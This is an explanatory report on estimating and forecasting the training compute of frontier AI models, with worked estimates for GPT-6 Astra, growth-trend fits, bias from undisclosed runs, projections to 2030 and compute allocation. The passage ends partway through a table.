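# Forecasting how much computing power frontier AI developers will use to train models, and what the forecasts mean for policy

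## What the size of a training run is and how it is calculated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is the usual measure of the size of a training run, and models trained with more of it have generally performed better. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train at the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models going back to 1950, tracks five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies decide privately how much compute to use for their next model and seldom publish the figure, even afterwards. Outsiders have to estimate it, and governments depend on these estimates when they write AI laws, plan electricity supply or restrict chip exports.

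The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. The largest training runs with public estimates now approach 10²⁷ FLOP, a 1 followed by 27 zeros. That would be enough to repeat the whole training of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2019, a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

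### What happens during training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training starts with random parameters. In the forward pass, the computers feed in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error. In the backward pass, the program works back through the model to find the small change to each parameter that would have reduced the error, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

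Pretraining is learning to predict large amounts of text or other data in this way. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. Inference is running the trained model to answer users or do tasks. It needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights.

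The stages are not fully separate when compute is counted. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts at each task, so much of post-training compute is inference. Other models may also take part in training. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. The usual definitions of training compute do not address whether the supervising models' own operations count toward Astra's total.

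### Two ways to count the operations

One method starts from the model and its data:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from adding the operations in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the token count includes each repetition. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so the calculation includes only those parameters.

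Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, includes a case that shows how rough the formula is. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, described a model with 213 million parameters. Its training used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's count, layer by layer, comes to about 7.0×10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from some 62 million parameters in tables that the model looks things up in and does not multiply by. Without them the formula gives 6.8×10¹⁸. (Such tables are a much smaller share of a large modern model, so the error shrinks.)

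The other method starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model for which OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

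Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the inputs, since the second usually involves a guess about utilisation. When it can use neither, it can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how compute affects test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

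Epoch AI labels each of its training compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an estimate can count as "likely" when it rests on a detailed leak or on the size of a data center. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, "speculative" because the training duration and hardware both come from secondhand reports.

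### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

The first formula does not help with Astra because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also declined to discuss the architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A trillion active parameters and 113 trillion tokens would give the same total as two trillion parameters and half the tokens, and no public evidence favours either pair.

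More is known about the hardware. Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip), and Axios reports that they are at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes a post by the chief executive of Nvidia, the supplier, that describes them as Grace Blackwell chips in racks of 72. The Next Web says the post almost certainly means 100,000 GPUs, in about 1,400 racks, although its loose wording could also mean 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI's own statements agree with the lower figure.

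| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | OpenAI's statement; a minimum, since it said "more than" |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Inferred from the chip type, assuming 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 35% | Guess, within the typical range |
| Duration | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | Guess |

Multiplying these gives about 6.8×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, which Our World in Data reported in December 2026 as the highest figure in the database.

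The two numbers differ by less than 40%, and a small change to any one guess would close the gap, such as assuming a run of 124 days or a utilisation of 48%. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates probably rely on the same public statement about the number of GPUs and would both be wrong if that statement was misleading.

Duration is the least certain input. According to *GPT 6*, an unofficial log of news about the model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was using the Abilene site in Texas to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. If that model was Astra, it was released nearly six months later, on 3 September. Post-training and safety testing would account for some of that time, but pretraining could easily have lasted longer than 90 days.

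The estimate also depends on the number format. Chips run faster when they handle numbers with fewer digits, and a Blackwell chip does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so switching to 8-bit would double the estimate if utilisation stayed the same. Together, different assumptions about training time, utilisation and number format can change the estimate tenfold. Sixty days at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic comes to 3.9×10²⁶ FLOP, and 180 days at 50% in 8-bit comes to 3.9×10²⁷.

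None of this covers post-training. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the company used the 100,000-plus GPUs for pretraining. OpenAI has given no comparable figure for the reinforcement learning that followed. Definitions also differ slightly. Our World in Data describes the database's total as pretraining plus fine-tuning (a form of post-training), while Epoch AI's documentation has a separate column for fine-tuning compute.

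The highest recorded estimate also may not belong to the largest run. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of these are among the newest leading models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for another 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one analyst's estimate, but it is well within the range of error of the estimate for Astra.

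### The same run in dollars and megawatts

A hundred thousand chips running for 90 days add up to 216 million chip-hours. These are easier to price when converted to H100-equivalents, which express any AI chip's computing speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's older H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets one H100-equivalent at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and rates the GB200, a Grace Blackwell chip, at 2.53 H100-equivalents. If Astra's chips were GB200s, the run used the equivalent of 253,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 546 million H100-hours.

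Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. The run would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion at those prices. But the prices are two years out of date, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If rents had fallen at the same rate, the run would cost roughly $0.4–0.6 billion, though strong demand may well have kept rents higher. Utilisation does not enter the calculation, because a developer pays the same for idle and busy chips. These figures are for renting the chips. Building the cluster costs several times as much, but the chips remain usable for years after the run ends.

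Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them would draw 209 megawatts. Cooling and other losses add around 8% at an efficient site, bringing the total to about 226 megawatts, roughly what 180,000 average American homes use. A 90-day run at full power would consume nearly 490 gigawatt-hours.

Electricity is a small part of the run's cost. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, cites an estimate that Microsoft pays around $100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the whole run costs about $49 million, which the rental price already includes. A developer therefore has little reason to worry about the cost of electricity, but it does need a site with a couple of hundred megawatts available.

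### What people mean by a compute forecast

"AI compute" can refer to at least five quantities, and a forecast that is accurate for one can be badly wrong for another.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | FLOP | The training of one model |
| Cost of that run | Dollars | Chip time for one model, sometimes with staff and other costs |
| R&D compute | Dollars or FLOP per year | All of a developer's experiments, failed runs and final runs |
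| Total capacity | Gigawatts or H100-equivalents | Every chip a developer can use, including those that serve customers |
| Models above a given size | A count | All developers, leaders and followers alike |

According to Epoch AI's figures, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown faster than cost because chips have improved, so anyone who predicts run size from spending alone will underestimate it, even if the spending forecast is correct.

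The compute used in a developer's largest training run and its total R&D compute can move in opposite directions, so a forecast of steady growth may be right for one but not the other. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released that February. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, was therefore probably higher than that of GPT-4.5.

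A developer's total capacity is larger still. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Astra's pretraining used chips equal to about 15% of that, and a smaller share of what OpenAI had by the time of the run. A single run is also a small part of a developer's spending. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is many times the rental cost of a run like Astra's.

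Headlines about new data centers are the main source of this confusion. A data center's size limits how large a training run it can support, but is a much weaker guide to what the developer will train. Huang posted that 400,000 more GPUs were "coming online next". If OpenAI used all of them for a single 90-day run, the run would take 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP, on the assumptions used for Astra. But OpenAI could instead divide them among customers, experiments and several smaller runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

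The number of models above a given size depends as much on the companies behind the leader as on the leader itself. A record run adds only one model to the count, while a dozen other companies reaching the scale of last year's largest runs would add a dozen or more. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, depending on the scenario. Lawmakers who write rules around such a threshold need this count more than the size of the largest run.

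### Why governments want the figure in advance

A run like Astra's may take three to six months, while most government responses to such runs take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and made the first major revision a year later. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the high-voltage lines that supply one can take much longer.

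If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be about 25 times bigger by the time a data center begun today was ready. At the same rate, it would grow about a thousandfold over four years and four months, the time between the AI Act's proposal and its first duties for general-purpose models.

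## What the record of past training runs shows

The simplest way to forecast the size of the next record training run is to extend the trend from earlier ones. Most public forecasts of this kind use Epoch AI's database of models, so they share its gaps and errors.

### What goes into the database

A model can enter Epoch AI's database if it is reliably documented, learns from data and has been trained, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Growth rates usually come from a smaller group, the "notable" models. A model counts as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or mattered historically. It also counts if its training cost exceeded $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers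 the one that took the most compute.

These rules select partly on compute, because a large run qualifies on cost alone, while a small one needs citations, users or a benchmark result. Citations take years to build up, so recent entries probably lean towards expensive models, which would push the fitted growth rate up somewhat.

Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models and gives a compute figure for 1,429 (38%) of them. The inputs for calculating compute are available even less often, with the number of chips given for 23% of models, training time for 15% and utilisation for 2%.

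### Estimating what developers do not publish

When a developer publishes enough information, analysts can check the hardware formula against the parameter formula. For Llama 2-70B, Meta's open model of 2023, Epoch AI multiplied 1.7 million hours on A100 chips by the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 40%, and got 7.7×10²³ FLOP. The parameter formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4×10²³ FLOP, about 9% more.

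Grok 4 is more typical of today's leading models. xAI, now SpaceXAI, released it in July 2025 without publishing its training compute. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on known details of the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. The database lists the run as 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or about 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 57% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be unusually high utilisation for such a large run, so either xAI did some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, where the same speed is only 29% of the peak, or one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's statements are often vague. Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶.

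If a developer reveals nothing useful about hardware, parameters or data, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. It checks the curves by holding back some of the scores and seeing how well the rest predict them.

A developer with better techniques can reach a high score with little compute, in which case this method overestimates the compute it used. Epoch AI reduced this error for leading models of 2024 by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Scores also help identify large models. To compile its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to be that large.

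The confidence grades ("confident", "likely" and "speculative", for errors of up to a factor of 3, 10 or 31) depend on how much the estimator had to assume. Our World in Data explains that an estimate would be graded "confident" if the developer disclosed 30,000 H100s running for 45 days, even without a utilisation figure, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only "likely" because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 chip but left out the number format, which could change the answer fourfold. "Speculative" estimates can rest on little more than a developer's mention of "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, according to Epoch AI.

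### Fitting a growth rate

Training compute has grown by multiplication, so analysts fit a line to its logarithm:

**log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year**

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the line's slope is b, compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ per year, so a slope of 0.7 means fivefold annual growth. In its analysis of models up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in the slope by bootstrapping. It drew 1,000 random resamples of the models, refitted the line to each, and took the range that held 90% of the slopes.

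| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

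Later estimates are similar. Using 428 notable models released up to September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), although the headline figure on the same page is 4.4. In December 2026, Our World in Data estimated growth since 2010 at roughly 4.3-fold a year. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6).

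The interval of 4.3 to 5.2 describes only the slope of the average. Individual models lie far from the trend line, and release dates account for just 60% of the variation in (log) compute. Grok 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, came out two days apart in July 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train and Kimi K2 took 3×10²⁴, a difference of more than 160 times. The size of the next record run is much more uncertain than the narrow interval suggests.

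The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Training compute for all language models grew 9.5-fold a year because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020, after which growth among the largest language models fell to about fivefold a year. On the same data, an earlier definition of large-scale models gives annual growth of 3.7-fold, while the top-10 definition gives 5.3-fold. Epoch AI also found strong evidence that growth among the top 10 slowed around 2018. This may be because researchers had until then used far less compute than was available, and runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

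Even the growth rate after 2018 depends on whether analysts include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind described in 2017. Most of their compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year without them and 3.3-fold with them. Its later list gives the two programs only 3.4×10²⁰ and 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP, well below the 6.6×10²¹ of a Google translation model from 2016, so they would no longer stand out. Epoch AI has apparently either lowered its estimates or stopped counting the simulated games. Such revisions can change estimates of past growth even if no new models are trained.

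To see whether the trend could have predicted the largest models of 2023, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, the OpenAI model of May 2020, which took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and fivefold growth gives 3×10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10²⁵. However, the data behind the growth rates already included GPT-4, which weakens the test. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for the top 10. Those rates give a range of about 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, which includes the GPT-4 estimate but is almost ninefold wide after less than three years.

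### Recent records against the trend

Models released after May 2024 are a fairer test because none of them could have influenced the fit. The largest run by then was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023 and which used an estimated 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The table below projects fourfold and fivefold annual growth from that run.

| Record run | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
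|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10²⁶ | 2.6×10²⁶ | 3.5×10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 4.5×10²⁶ | 6.5×10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4×10²⁶ | 2.2×10²⁷ | 4.1×10²⁷ |

The trend predicted the compute used in record training runs very well until the summer of 2025. It then overestimated Astra's training compute by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.4. The record grew only 1.9-fold in the 14 months from Grok 4 to Astra, or about 1.7-fold a year. At fivefold annual growth, it would have grown 6.4-fold over the same period.

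Errors in the two estimates could account for the whole shortfall. If both estimates deserved a "confident" grade and their errors were independent, the 90% interval for the true ratio between them would run from 0.4 to 8.9, which includes 6.4. If both were only "likely", the interval would widen to 0.07 to 49.

Chip-hours are no more conclusive, partly because the length of Astra's run is a guess. A 90-day run on its chips comes to about 546 million H100-hours, or 2.2 times the estimate for Grok 4. A 180-day run would raise the ratio to 4.4, close to the 4.9 that fourfold annual growth implies. The estimate for Astra may also leave out the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, if it is based only on OpenAI's count of GPUs.

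Records also tend to come in jumps. In Epoch AI's list, the compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of only 1.2 in the 14 months after GPT-3, from 3.1×10²³ to 3.7×10²³ FLOP in August 2021. Eight months later, Google's PaLM used 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times as much, so the slow growth up to August 2021 was not the start of a lasting slowdown.

There is better evidence for a milder slowdown. OpenAI's largest runs grew about 3.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, February 2025) and about 2.7-fold a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra (GPT-5, which came between them, was a smaller run). OpenAI's pace therefore barely changed when the record seemed to stall. The record looks flat mainly because xAI had moved ahead of its competitors. Its Grok 4 took 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had to exceed that to set a new record. From GPT-4 to Astra, the record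 grew about threefold a year.

Growth of about threefold fits the recent estimates better than either an unbroken fivefold trend or a near halt. But a single undisclosed run of 2–4×10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to put the record back on the fivefold trend. A LessWrong post suggested that another 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, which would close only part of the gap.

### What missing figures do to the trend

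Undisclosed runs are a serious possibility because the missing models are mostly the ones that matter for forecasting frontier training compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 62 AI systems for the data a forecaster would need. All 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had a training compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including all those released in 2026.

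Costa chose the systems for an attempted analysis of compute and capability, so 19 out of 27 is not an estimate for the whole industry. The audit also missed Astra, a closed model with an estimate, which was released three weeks after the cutoff of 12 August 2026. Astra may be an exception, though, because outsiders could use OpenAI's statement about the number of chips.

Epoch AI's trend data show the same pattern. They include ten models from May to September 2025, and all except Grok 4 were trained with 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP or less. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out in those months but are missing because the analysis excludes any model without a compute figure.

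Costa argues that compute figures are not missing at random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are open. Random gaps would make the fitted line less certain but would not bias it. When the largest recent runs are the most likely to be missing, the line bends down at the end and growth looks too slow.

The effect is much stronger over short periods. Suppose the compute used to train leading models grew fivefold a year for six years, but in the final year compute figures were available only for models that used a third as much as the leaders. Comparing the start with the end would give growth of 4.2-fold a year. Comparing only the last two years would give 1.7-fold, which happens to be the rate at which the record grew between Grok 4 and Astra. An estimate of long-run growth can therefore be roughly right despite a good deal of secrecy, but the same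 secrecy makes a claim about the past year unreliable.

Missing models can only lower the estimate of the largest training run, since adding a model to a list never reduces its maximum. Estimation errors tend to raise it, because a model whose compute is greatly overestimated is more likely to top the list. Estimates based on test scores can also exaggerate growth by attributing gains from better methods to extra compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how far these biases cancel out.

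They also make it hard to interpret the unchanged official growth rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the five largest at any time, had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because that fit includes five years of rapid growth, a weak final year hardly changes it. Compute for the top five can also keep growing while the largest training run stays the same size, as other developers catch up with the leader.

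### A projection to September 2030

Starting from Astra's 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, four more years of growth give the following.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Multiple of Astra | Largest run, September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73× | Grok 4 to Astra | 9 | 8.4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 39 | 3.7×10²⁸ FLOP |
| 3× | GPT-4 to Astra | 81 | 7.6×10²⁸ FLOP |
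| 4× | Low end of the interval for frontier language models | 256 | 2.4×10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5× | Central estimate for frontier language models | 625 | 5.9×10²⁹ FLOP |

The growth rate affects the forecasts far more than the starting point does. If the estimate for Astra is wrong by a factor of 3, every forecast shifts by the same factor, which is only about eight months of growth at the fivefold rate. Growth of fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold makes the forecast for 2030 16 times larger.

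The choice of starting point can also be an unstated choice of model. A forecaster who starts from Astra assumes that the recent shortfall is permanent. One who thinks that Astra was a temporary dip, or that larger runs are missing from the data, would start from the trend line instead. Extending fivefold annual growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra gives 2.6×10³⁰ FLOP for September 2030, more than four times the highest figure in the table.

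Dates are easier to forecast than sizes. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 11 times the size of Astra, would arrive in February 2028 at fivefold annual growth, in May 2028 at fourfold and around April 2029 at 2.5-fold. Those dates span only 14 months, but the same growth rates give sizes for the largest run of 2030 that differ by a factor of 16.

Part of the past growth in compute came from longer training runs, which cannot keep lengthening for long. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. On the current trend, frontier models would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. If Astra's pretraining took 90 days, extending it to nine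 months would provide only a factor of 3 towards the 625-fold increase in the table's highest projection. More chips, faster chips or better utilisation would have to provide a further factor of 208.

### Why the largest run is often not the best model

Over long periods, models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to larger scale. But among models released in the same year, the one trained with the most compute often does not perform best.

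A larger training run does not always produce a markedly better model. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, over six times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an even earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Grok 4 was the largest known run for more than a year, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and that algorithms are hard while money is "costly, but easy".

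Developers differ in the quality of their data and training methods, and one whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival that uses several times as much compute. They also differ in how much reinforcement learning they add after pretraining. In 2025, adding more of it often improved a model more cheaply than a larger pretraining run would have.

A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses to answer a question. Astra has several settings for how long it works on a problem. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into a single index, scores it at 43 on the lowest setting and 57 on the highest. The weights, and so the training compute, are the same in both cases.

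Such differences make it hard to predict models' abilities from a compute forecast, and the missing figures make it harder. In Costa's sample, only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Costa could draw a line through the seven points, but could not tell how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better algorithms, better data or more effort during testing.

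## How a developer divides its compute between training, experiments and users

Extending a trend can predict the size of the next record training run, but it doesn't explain why a developer would choose that size. New chips take months or years to arrive, so at any moment a developer must divide a fixed stock of them between training and other uses. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University described the choice to the publication Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. Experiments are a fourth use, and were probably OpenAI's largest in 2024.

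### Splitting a training budget between parameters and data

Because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer can spend the same budget on a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. Until 2022 most developers favoured large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The usual guidance at the time, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, was that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

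Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For each level of compute, they looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token. They found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as much of each. At the scales they studied, this came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

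To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests. Because it had a quarter of the parameters, it also took about a quarter as much compute to run.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute in FLOP equals 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A run of Astra's estimated size, 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, would train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model would probably have fewer active parameters and more tokens. A run 100 times larger would need 560 trillion tokens, so a shortage of good data could limit training even at a developer with plenty of chips.

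The rule takes the training budget as given, so it cannot predict how large that budget will be. It also leaves out use after training, when a successful model may process far more text for its users than it was trained on.

### Why expected use favours smaller models

Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the compute for a model over its whole life is:

**lifetime compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed for users**

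Shrinking the model reduces both terms, but the developer must then train on more data to reach the same quality. How much more depends on the relationship between loss, parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-analysed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and corrected the published formula to:

**loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366**

The first number is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or data. The table below compares a model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with two smaller models trained on enough data to reach the same loss. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

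| Parameters | Training tokens | Training alone | With 1 trillion tokens of use | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| 25 billion | 43 trillion | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

A developer that expects to process only a trillion tokens for users should train the 100-billion-parameter model. Halving the model to 50 billion parameters adds 31% to the training compute but halves the compute needed for each token afterwards, so it saves compute overall after about 3.7 trillion tokens of use. Halving it again is worthwhile only for a very popular model, because the 25-billion-parameter version uses less total compute than the 50-billion one only after around 100 trillion tokens. A model with fewer than about 15 billion parameters could not reach the same loss with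 any amount of data.

The actual break-even point is probably lower, because chip utilisation is lower in inference than in training. If an operation costs twice as much in inference, the 50-billion-parameter model breaks even after 1.9 trillion tokens. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also use more tokens per question, which increases the advantage of a small model.

Developers train small models well past Hoffmann's ratio. Meta announced in April 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters.

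Heavy use therefore leads developers to build smaller models, but it does not necessarily make training runs smaller. In the example, the 50-billion-parameter model takes more training compute than the 100-billion one because it needs more data to make up for its smaller size. A developer can also train a very large model, distil it by training a smaller model on its outputs, and offer only the smaller one to the public. The size of the developer's largest training run then depends much less on the cost of serving users.

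### The share of compute spent on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. The rest of the R&D spending, about $4.5 billion, went to experiments and other development work and made up two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending that year.

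Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's experiments indirectly, by subtracting the estimated cost of the final training runs from total spending on R&D compute. Press reports of OpenAI's spending gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI had actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, for an R&D total of $5 billion. The resulting estimate for experiments includes small-scale tests, failed runs, the generation of synthetic training data and any models that OpenAI never released.

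Models usually appear some months after training, so Epoch AI counted those released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total.

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low estimate | High estimate |
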